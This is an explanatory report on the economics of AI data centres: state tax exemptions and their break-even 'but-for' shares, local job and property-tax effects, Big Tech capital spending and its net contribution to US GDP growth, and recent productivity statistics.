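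In Minnesota, data centre construction brought the state $22.6 million in extra tax in 2013, the busiest year, but nothing in 2022. The state still waived $98 million in tax in 2022, partly because companies keep buying equipment for data centres they have already built. Over 12 years it waived about $1.05 billion, or about $1.5 million for each of the 677 permanent jobs that the qualifying data centres had at the end of that period.

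Industry groups report better returns. Justice and Shepherd summarise a 2025 study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation, which found that state and local governments collected $2.10 for every dollar they waived. It counted $5.2 billion of tax between 2017 and 2024 and a net gain of $2.7 billion, which implies that governments waived $2.5 billion. Dividing all $5.2 billion by that amount gives the $2.10 return, so the study appears to credit the incentives with every data centre in Ohio. If only 30 per cent had come because of the incentives, governments would have gained 63 cents of tax from those data centres for every dollar waived, but given up 70 cents from the ones that would have come anyway, a net loss of about 7 cents. That is much closer to breaking even than Georgia came, mainly because the Ohio figure includes local taxes.

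A tax exemption can lose money for the government and still enlarge the state's economy. Justice and Shepherd estimate that between 2018 and 2030 Georgia's exemption will add $2.86 to the state's output for each dollar of lost revenue, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. In Minnesota the exemption added 98 cents, and public spending would have added $1.19. Georgia's figure is higher largely because companies are still building there, and it assumes that they will continue until 2030. Output also includes profits that leave the state.

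### How JLARC's ranking depends on the but-for share

JLARC estimates that for every $1 million waived, the exemption adds 84 jobs and about $6 million of income, compared with 58 jobs and $5 million for the average Virginia incentive. Among the types of incentive it compared, only grants did better. In a column for Cardinal News, Dwayne Yancey called the exemption's result a 6.1-to-1 return on investment.

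The $6 is income that Virginians receive. The state gets only the tax on it, which is already part of the 48 cents. The $6 also depends on the but-for share. If JLARC assumed 90 per cent and the true figure is 30, the exemption adds 28 jobs and $2 million of income per $1 million waived, well below the average incentive. Georgia's evaluation, which used 30 per cent, works out at 21 jobs and $1.6 million.

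A fair new ranking would also need better estimates of the share of projects that would not have happened without each of the other incentives, and some of those shares might also fall. But JLARC said in 2019 that the exemption probably sways more projects than the typical incentive does, and its high rank depends heavily on that assumption. The exemption cost $223,125 per data-centre job, compared with $4,189 per job for the average incentive.

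Yancey thinks only ending the exemption would show for certain whether companies need it. A state that tried this would learn the answer slowly, because companies with existing agreements would keep their exemptions.

### What the large job totals include

JLARC credits the industry with about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, just over 1 per cent of the state's employment. Of these, 59,000 depend on construction and equipment and 15,000 on running the data centres. Only 4,400 are data-centre employees. Including contractors such as electricians and security guards, more than 8,000 people work at the sites full time.

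The larger job totals come from input-output models, which use fixed ratios to estimate how many jobs spending supports at the site, at its suppliers and in local services (*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, 2026). In Georgia's model, each job inside a data centre supports 1.9 others across the state.

The economist Michael Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that such models count gross rather than net jobs. They assume every vacancy adds a worker to the region. If a data centre hires an electrician from a local hospital that cannot find a replacement, the model counts a new job although no more people in the area are in work than before. This matters most when skilled builders are scarce, as in a construction boom.

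Company representatives told JLARC that a data centre of 250,000 square feet takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and then employs about 50 people full time. If an average of 750 people worked on site for 15 months, construction would provide about 940 years of work, as much as the finished building provides in 19 years. The permanent jobs pay well, about $100,000 a year on average, but some warehouses employ nearly eight times as many people in the same space.

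Estimates of the national workforce differ even more. Food & Water Watch calculates that as few as 23,000 people worked in data centres in 2024, while PwC estimates 1.0 million direct jobs. The lower figure is much closer to the number of people working on site. Virginia has 8,000 on-site workers, and the northern part of the state has about a quarter of the data-centre capacity in the Americas, which suggests a total of around 30,000.

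### What happened in counties that got a data centre

Economists who want net effects compare places instead of multiplying spending.

| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Pay | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | Host counties with a weighted mix of similar counties | Private jobs up 4–5%, or about 4,400 in the median host county | Weekly wages up 3% | No clear change |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with a data centre and places where companies cancelled one | About 100–200 in a typical county | No change | Up 2–5% |
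| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | Counties with more and less data-centre growth, 1995–2020 | Up about 3.9% for each 2.7-fold rise in data-centre revenue | Total wages up | Up |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data centre, and similar counties without one | Up 3.5% | Up 5% | – |
| Hicks | Texas counties with and without data centres | No clear gain in information jobs; about 195 building jobs | – | – |

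The most informative change is in Bahar and Wright's revised study, which uses about 1,500 data centres and 52 projects that companies announced and then cancelled. The sites of cancelled projects are a better comparison than ordinary counties, because companies had already judged their land, power and fibre good enough. The comparison is still imperfect, because a worsening local economy or power supply may have led a company to cancel.

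With this design, employment rose over the first decade by 56 per cent in data processing and 43 per cent in telecommunications. Because both industries are small, this amounts to only 100–200 jobs. The earlier figure of 4,400 covered all private employment, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Bahar and Wright also withdrew their finding that wages rise. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though these results do little to help the companies' case.

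Alvarez and colleagues, using instruments based on data-centre growth abroad, found a 3.9 per cent gain in total employment. The gain falls to 2.6 per cent, and could be due to chance, when they compare counties only with others in the same state. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect general growth in states such as Texas and Virginia. The result also depends on a small group of places, because only 7.6 per cent of counties had a data centre by 2020. A later version of the paper, with a new instrument, again finds gains in jobs, income and house prices, with construction gains strongest early on. It also finds that more water is drawn for public supply.

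Yue and Zeng find that the gains build slowly. Employment was only 0.9 per cent higher in the first three years after a data centre opened and 3.5 per cent higher in the longer run. Metropolitan counties gained 4.1 per cent in jobs and 5.5 per cent in wages, while rural counties gained almost nothing. They argue that cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, so more of the money stays nearby. In rural counties the operator brings in specialists from outside. The one measurable rural benefit was a small fall in unemployment, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*

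### Why the studies disagree

The larger estimates seem to include more than the data centre itself. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a gain of 3.5 per cent is 3,500 jobs. A site often employs fewer than 100 people, so each job there would have to support at least 34 others. Bahar and Wright cite earlier research in which a new job in an industry that sells outside the area supports about 1.6 others, or about 2.5 if it is in high technology. The rest of the 3,500 must come from construction, later data centres, or growth that the county would have had anyway.

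Later data centres account for some of the gains. About half the host counties in the May paper went on to attract more data centres, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. A county that gets only one should not expect gains that large.

Growth that companies foresaw when they chose a site probably accounts for more of the measured effect, and Yue and Zeng's estimates include it as part of the data centre's effect. This could also widen the estimated gap between metropolitan and rural counties, because metropolitan sites have more growth that would have happened without a data centre.

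The studies also measure pay differently. Bahar and Wright use average weekly pay, while Alvarez and colleagues use the total wages that residents report on their tax returns, which rise when more people work even if nobody gets a raise.

The evidence on whether data centres take workers from other employers is mixed. In the May paper, neighbouring counties did not lose jobs and employment across whole commuting areas rose by 1.7 per cent, which suggests that host counties were not simply taking workers from their neighbours. Hicks found that data-processing jobs increased in Texas host counties, but losses elsewhere in the information industry offset them. Some of those workers may have done the same job under a new industry label, since telecommunications companies have been shrinking as data-processing companies grow. A separate note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*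 (Bahar and Wright, 2026), attributes the growth in data processing to the operator's own staff, not to other firms that followed it.

The 2 to 5 per cent rise in house prices is worth $6,000 to $15,000 to the owner of a $300,000 house. Renters whose pay has not risen gain nothing and may face higher rents.

### Whether older data centres resemble AI campuses

Most of this evidence comes from data centres built before the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues' data end in 2020, and the median facility in Yue and Zeng's study had a capacity of only 10 megawatts. A hyperscale campus typically draws 100 to 500 megawatts and employs 50 to 200 operations staff, according to Bahar and Wright.

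Permanent staffing depends largely on the size and upkeep of the building, and AI equipment packs far more value and power into the same space. Permanent jobs per dollar are therefore likely to be lower than in the older data. The construction phase is larger and can last five years or more on a big campus, so there may be more temporary jobs than past studies found. If a rural area doesn't have enough electricians, many of those jobs will go to people who leave when the project ends.

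AI may also change where data centres are built. JLARC notes that data centres that train AI models do not need to be close to customers, so companies can put them in remote places that could never attract a cloud or colocation site. Yue and Zeng found almost no gain in jobs in such counties. If AI moves construction away from cities, the average local benefit could fall even as investment rises, and the host county's benefit will depend mainly on property tax.

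### Local property tax

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the best case for the local tax benefits of data centres. They supplied 31 per cent of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, and the county has used the money to cut its real estate tax rate and build up reserves. Most of the data centres' taxable value is in computers, so it recovers each time companies replace the machines.

Counting local tax lowers the break-even share. If local governments collect *L* dollars of property tax for each dollar of sales tax waived, the share becomes 1/(1 + *T* + *L*). Loudoun collected $733 million in 2024, nearly 40 cents for each dollar that Virginia waived statewide in fiscal 2025. With *T* at 50 cents and *L* at 40, the public as a whole breaks even at a but-for share of 53 per cent instead of 67. The true figure for Virginia would be lower still, because other counties also collect property tax.

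Few places can copy Loudoun, because government contractors and laboratories clustered near Dulles airport decades before the exemption existed, and internet companies followed in the 1990s. Many of its data centres might have come without a tax break, and Bahar and Wright leave established hubs like it out of their study because those early advantages make a fair comparison difficult. A county that earns a third of its revenue from one industry also takes a risk. Servers lose taxable value each year, so the county's income falls if companies keep them longer.

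The local tax revenue from a data centre varies widely within Virginia because some counties have cut their rates sharply to attract the industry. JLARC calculated that a site with $150 million of computer equipment would pay $10.8 million in equipment tax over five years in one county and $0.4 million in another. In Prince William County, which has the second-largest market of the five JLARC examined, data centres supplied 7 per cent of local revenue.

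A county can judge an abatement by the but-for share, the proportion of projects that would not have come without it. Georgia's auditors described a typical complex of three buildings near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, with a normal property-tax bill of $33.6 million. Local governments waive $5.9 million of it and collect about $27.8 million. They collect more than they would without the abatement if more than about 17 per cent of such projects come only because of it. If they waived 90 per cent of the bill, at least 90 per cent of the projects would have to depend on the abatement.

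A tax break is more likely to change which county a data centre goes to than which state, because a company can often find a similar site in the next county. But neighbouring counties, like rival states, can each be right that a tax break would win the project and still lose most of the tax revenue by bidding against each other.

Property tax is most of what a rural county gains from a data centre. Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, attracted Microsoft in 2010 because it already had a suitable site, and has since used data-centre revenue to build schools. A rural county that waived nearly all the tax would be left with a few dozen permanent jobs, some held by commuters from elsewhere.

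## How much capital goes into AI, and how much of it counts as growth

The national case for data centres depends on the scale of investment. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, more than the world invested in oil and gas production. The IEA expected their spending to rise by another 75 per cent in 2026, to about $700 billion.

Spending is running slightly ahead of that forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the figures that four of the companies gave investors in October.

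| Company | Spending, July–September 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
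| All four | $210 billion | +84% | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its growth rate is calculated from the other numbers. For 2027, Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably pass $1 trillion.

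The four companies are spending $210 billion a quarter, a yearly rate equal to about 2.6 per cent of US GDP. That overstates what AI adds to American investment, because some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that about 70 per cent stays in the United States, which would bring the share down to 1.8 per cent. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because Amazon also builds warehouses. But the companies increasingly lease data centres that others have built, and capital expenditure leaves out much of that cost.

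### What the money buys and how long it lasts

About two-thirds of the capital spent on AI infrastructure goes on computers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that installing one Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, costs about $4.5 million. The rack itself costs about $3 million, electrical systems $530,000, cooling $380,000, the building $240,000, land $120,000 and other items $240,000. A company that builds its own power plant pays more. Alphabet's accounts show a similar split, with 65 per cent of its spending on computing infrastructure in the third quarter going on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres.

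Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and its data centres between seven and 40. When a company calculates its profit, it spreads the cost of a machine over the machine's expected life. Alphabet spent up to $33 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter, which would reduce its profit by about $5.6 billion a year if spread over six years, or $11.1 billion a year for the same machines if spread over three. If the six-year estimate is too long, Alphabet's reported profits are too high now and will be lower later as a result.

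New chips can make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that extreme heat may make GPUs fail sooner. But owners can keep older chips useful for longer by moving them to less demanding work, and chips may now be improving more slowly than they used to. A company with $100 billion of servers would spend about $17 billion a year replacing them if they last six years, and about $33 billion if they last three.

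### How companies pay for it

Until recently, the four companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses earned and still have plenty left. That remainder, called free cash flow, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. It was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Over the whole year, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in.

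A company that spends more than it brings in has to use up its savings, borrow, or sell shares. The IEA considers the investment too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of building will depend on what lenders and shareholders expect to earn. Shareholders were already nervous in October, when Alphabet lost almost 13 per cent of its market value, about $500 billion, in one day, though they were also worried about slow growth in its search business.

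Outside investors are paying for some projects directly. Meta is putting up 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8 billion, and will rent them starting in 2028 and 2029. Meta avoids most of the upfront cost but will owe years of rent. Alphabet has also made commitments that will be hard to reverse. At the end of September it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment and energy, and to another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. The purchases are more than four times what it plans to invest in 2026.

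### Whether the revenue covers the cost

Carpinelli and colleagues found that in October 2025 cloud companies' list prices for renting the equivalent of a $4.5 million AI rack installation were between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year. They conclude that, at those prices, a fully used data centre earns back its cost in about a year.

That is close to a best case, because large customers negotiate discounts and machines sometimes stand idle. If an owner gives a 50 per cent discount on the lowest of those prices and rents the rack out only half the time, the rack brings in about $1.7 million a year and takes three years to pay for itself. Walczak estimates that a leading data centre would be replacing it by then.

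Cloud revenue is growing fast, but companies don't report how much of it comes from AI. The three largest cloud businesses took in about $350 billion in the year to September 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services such as web hosting probably still made up most of that revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Microsoft's rose by 48 per cent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply.

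Some of that demand comes from AI companies that the cloud companies have financed. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Computing paid for with investors' money is weaker evidence of lasting demand than computing paid for out of sales. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) cites bank records showing that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Business customers will therefore have to provide most of the revenue.

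### How spending turns into growth

Suppose a country produces $30 trillion a year, and its companies spend $200 billion more on AI than they did the year before. If domestic firms supply everything, the extra spending adds 0.67 percentage points to growth, because $200 billion is 0.67 per cent of $30 trillion. If 60 per cent goes on imported equipment, domestic firms supply only $80 billion, which adds 0.27 points.

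Imports do not reduce GDP, although many news reports imply that they do. Statisticians add up what households, companies and governments buy, add exports, and then subtract imports because they were produced abroad. The $120 billion of foreign equipment in the example is added as investment and subtracted as imports, so the two cancel out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes this mistake. It reports an estimate by the analysis firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI investment is holding the economy back. The estimate leaves out the investment that those imports made possible.

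Official US growth rates are for one quarter, expressed as if it continued for a year. Soto and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, calculate contributions with a formula that is roughly

contribution = 4 × share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth during the quarter.

If companies spend on AI at a rate of $1 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy, that spending equals 3.3 per cent of the economy. If it grows by 5 per cent in a quarter after inflation, it contributes about 0.67 percentage points to annualised growth (4 × 3.33 × 0.05).

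Quarterly estimates can mislead when equipment is imported in one quarter and installed in the next. Servers that arrive in September count as imports and as an increase in inventories. When the owner installs them in November, investment rises and inventories fall. Neither step changes GDP, but an analyst who looks only at investment and imports will find that AI slowed growth in the third quarter and sped it up in the fourth. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier mostly avoids this.

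### Why estimates of AI's share range from nothing to nearly everything

The most widely quoted figure is Furman's calculation that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only about 4 per cent of GDP. Without that spending, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global reached 80 per cent for the same period, but as a share of growth in private domestic demand, which excludes trade, government spending and inventories.

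Later estimates subtract imports, and the table compares the main ones. The figures for Soto and colleagues come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of GDP growth |
| Panday and Gruenwald | First half of 2025 | The same, plus research and development and the construction of data centres and power facilities | Not subtracted | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
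| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Subtracted | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Partly subtracted | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | Partly subtracted | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Knightley, broad | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, data centres | Not subtracted | 50% of GDP growth |
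| Knightley, narrow | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Subtracted | 36% of GDP growth |

Whether imports are subtracted makes the largest difference to the estimates. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and less than 0.3 points afterwards. For the end of 2025, Soto and colleagues calculate that subtracting imports reduces the contribution from 0.75 points to 0.14. Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, calculates that American technology imports tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, while exports rose from $9 billion to $17 billion.

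Analysts disagree about which spending belongs to AI, because the national accounts have no category for it. Information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments, so Knightley prefers to count only computers, though these include ordinary office machines. Software is a bigger problem, since companies spend roughly three times as much on it as on computers and much of it has little to do with AI. Knightley estimates that AI spending accounts for about a third of growth, assuming that AI explains most of the recent increase in both computer and software spending. He accepts that this assumption probably makes his estimate too high.

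Another approach is to count only spending above its earlier trend. Panday and Gruenwald estimate that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 per cent larger than it would have been if technology investment had kept growing at its 2011–2022 pace. Soto and colleagues warn, however, that the old trend becomes a less reliable baseline each year.

Percentages of growth are especially unreliable because they depend on how fast everything else grew. The 0.14 points at the end of 2025 were about 70 per cent of that quarter's growth, which the government now puts at only 0.2 per cent. The 0.73 points in the next quarter were five times as large but made up only 35 per cent of growth of 2.1 per cent. Revisions to the growth figures also change these percentages. When Carpinelli and colleagues wrote, official figures showed the economy shrinking at a rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter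 of 2025. They now show it growing by 0.1 per cent, so Furman's 92 per cent would probably be different today.

Estimates can differ widely even for the same quarter. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, counted hardware, software, data centres and research and development for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Gizmodo gives their result as 39 per cent of growth in the third quarter of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate for that quarter, 0.2 percentage points, is about 5 per cent of growth. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 as a whole.

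The import-adjusted estimates could be too high or too low. Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the value of imported computers, because households buy some of them. They take that proportion from all capital and consumer goods, but servers probably make up a much larger share of computer imports. If so, they subtract too little and their estimate of 0.73 points is too high. Carpinelli and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. When Nvidia designs a chip in California and a factory in Asia makes it, the price of the imported server includes Nvidia's profit. Official figures may not record all of that American income as an export, in which case subtracting the server's full price removes some American output.

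Percentage points are therefore a safer guide than shares. In the quarters that Carpinelli and Soto and their colleagues measured, AI investment added about 0.1 to 0.7 points to annual growth after subtracting imports. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the first three quarters of 2025, so it was usually the larger source of growth.

Carpinelli and colleagues also estimated the contribution to growth using the output of technology industries rather than equipment spending. That contribution was 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40 per cent of growth over the two quarters. This method captures services sold from data centres that are already open, which the investment figures miss, but it also includes much work unrelated to AI.

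### What growth would have been without AI

All these figures measure how much of the growth consisted of AI investment. They do not measure how much slower the economy would have grown without it, because the electricians, lenders and power plants that served data centres would have done other work. When Furman published the 92 per cent figure, he reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might "in very rough terms" have made up about half of the loss. In the invented economy, that would cut AI's real effect from 0.27 points to about 0.13.

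There is some evidence that AI has displaced other investment. According to Knightley, business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six quarters in a row up to the start of 2026. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) finds that all the recent growth in listed companies' capital and research spending came from the largest firms that are positive about AI. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) reports that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers. After falling for decades, the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which raises costs for every other buyer too.

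Investment outside AI may also be weak for other reasons. Factory building fell after a wave of federal subsidies for chip plants ended, and Panday and Gruenwald blame high borrowing costs and uncertain policy for the weakness of other investment in 2025. Many economists think AI explains most of the past year's rise of about 1 percentage point in long-term interest rates, but Baker suspects the reason may be that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. By the third quarter of 2026 housing construction had fallen in six of the previous seven quarters, but most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in the two months before Baker wrote, at the end of October. Higher rates caused by AI can therefore explain little of the earlier decline in housing.

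Displacement is more likely now than when Furman made his estimate, because fewer workers are idle. Hiring was weak in 2025, but by October 2026 new claims for unemployment benefit were at their lowest since 1969, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The AI boom has also made shareholders richer, and the investment figures leave out the extra spending that results. American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the end of 2022, according to Knightley. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, a low rate because the rich own most of the shares. That gives about $500 billion of extra spending over three and a half years, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. Knightley attributes the whole increase in household wealth to AI, but share prices would probably have risen somewhat without it. If AI caused half the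 increase, the effect would be 0.22 per cent of GDP. Furman's model, which includes the stock market, gives about 0.3 per cent. On any of these estimates, the effect is a one-off rise in the level of spending and does not add to growth every year.

### The third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. Growth in the second quarter was 2.2 per cent. The bureau had first estimated 3.4 per cent for the third quarter. The revision reflected more consumer spending and more investment, some of it in AI, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

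AI spending adds much less to growth in these figures once imports are subtracted. In the first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and in software at 9.6 per cent, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Trade subtracted 3.3 points from growth because imports rose and exports fell. Using the revised data, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. On this measure, AI equipment and software contributed almost nothing to the 4.3 per cent growth.

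Chinn's result is probably a little too low because it leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States. Imported equipment that companies had not yet installed would also have counted as inventories, which added 1.6 points to growth in the first estimate. Nobody has published how much of that was AI hardware. Euler found that semiconductors, computers, components and telecoms equipment made up 28 per cent of all US imports in the quarter. Kommersant links the surge to a 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon products, such as solar cells, that was due to start on 4 December. If companies were buying early, imports should fall afterwards, but the goods trade deficit widened from $135.1 billion in September to $149.5 billion in October.

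Most of the growth therefore came from elsewhere. Consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the first estimate, faster than wages could support, and Baker thinks richer households were spending their stock market gains. Defence spending rose at an annual rate of 11.7 per cent because of the war with Iran. AI probably helped growth more through the stock market than through the building of data centres, though the stock market effect is much harder to measure.

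### If spending only stopped rising

AI investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. Suppose AI spending in a $30 trillion economy rises from $400 billion to $600 billion, stays there for a year and then falls back to $400 billion. Before accounting for imports, the rise adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth, the flat year adds nothing, and the fall subtracts about 0.7 points.

| Year | AI spending | Effect on growth before imports | Effect on growth if 60% is imported |
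|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 billion | +0.67 points | +0.27 points |
| 2 | $600 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $400 billion | −0.67 points | −0.27 points |

If companies spend the same record amount in the second year, growth is 0.27 points lower than the year before, other things equal. Based on the estimate by Soto and colleagues, US growth in the first quarter of 2026 would have been about 1.4 per cent instead of 2.1 per cent if AI investment had stayed level. That would have been a slowdown, but well short of a recession. Imports reduce the effect on US growth whether investment rises or falls, because foreign factories gain or lose much of the business.

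Flat dollar spending could still reduce growth slightly, because official growth rates are adjusted for price changes. If computer prices rise 13 per cent and companies spend the same amount, they get about 12 per cent fewer computers, and the accounts record a fall in investment.

AI spending can add less to growth even while it keeps rising. The four companies' spending is on course to increase by roughly $300 billion in 2026. If it reached a record $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, the increase would be $260 billion to $280 billion, a smaller boost to growth than in 2026. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". They expected both overall growth and growth in consumer spending to slow to 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter.

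A fall in share prices could do more damage than investment that merely stops growing. Knightley's figure implies that households spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, the $500 billion that Alphabet lost in a day would reduce consumer spending by only about $7.5 billion. But if a third of the $33 trillion gain in household assets disappeared, households would eventually spend about $165 billion less, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. The news that stopped companies increasing their investment might well cause such a fall.

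Other parts of the economy would make up some of the loss. Interest rates would probably fall, and builders could return to housing and other projects. Existing data centres would also keep selling services. Carpinelli and colleagues think that revenue from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This assumes that the buildings stay full, that rental prices do not fall and that most customers are final users. GDP directly counts AI subscriptions bought by households and services sold to foreign customers. It does not count a carmaker's subscription separately, because that is a cost of making cars, so the carmaker's use of AI adds to GDP only if the company produces more or better cars as a result.

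## Whether AI has raised measured productivity

If a carmaker uses AI to build more cars with the same staff, output per hour rises. Across US businesses outside farming, output per hour was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. In November the bureau had estimated the increase at 2.1 per cent, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

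### The official record

Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent is well above the average of 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. It is slower than between 1995 and 2004, when computers and the internet helped to lift growth to nearly 3 per cent a year.

Growth looks much stronger in the third quarter alone. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, which Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) called the strongest increase in six years. Output rose at the same rate while hours worked did not change. Businesses often meet a jump in sales with existing staff and hire later, so part of the gain may disappear when hours catch up.

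Single quarters are also unreliable because the bureau revises them heavily. Its first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6 per cent. In the spring, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* described a revival in US productivity growth. The bureau first estimated growth for that quarter at only 0.8 per cent, then cut the figure to 0.3 per cent in June (Quartz, 2026). Yearly figures are steadier. The latest revision added 1.3 points to the quarter's annual rate but only 0.3 points to growth over the year.

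The gains are also uneven. Output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing over the year but rose by 5.0 per cent at corporations outside finance, twice the rate for business as a whole. Statisticians calculate these corporations' output from costs and incomes, including profits, and profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent. If the price indexes miss some of the price increases behind those profits, part of the 5.0 per cent reflects higher margins rather than higher output.

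Workers have received little of the gain so far. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, less than a third of the growth in output per hour. Pay and benefits made up 52.7 per cent of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

### Equipment, skills and TFP

Each year the bureau splits growth in output per hour into three parts:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour) + skills + TFP.

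Capital includes software and research as well as buildings and machines. In 2025 capital per hour grew by 2.3 per cent and capital's share was about 40 per cent, so capital contributed about 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the split for private businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). The figures are average yearly growth in per cent and may not sum exactly because of rounding.

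| Period | Output per hour | From capital per hour | From skills | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Growth in total factor productivity almost halved in 2025, which accounts for most of that year's slowdown in output per hour. It was 1.6 per cent in 2023 and slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while more businesses were adopting AI.

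The recent average growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) depends on the starting year. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, TFP grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, as fast as in 2000–07. But TFP had fallen by 1.1 per cent in 2022, so some of that growth was recovery. Including 2022 lowers the average to 0.7 per cent, barely above the rate in 2007–19.

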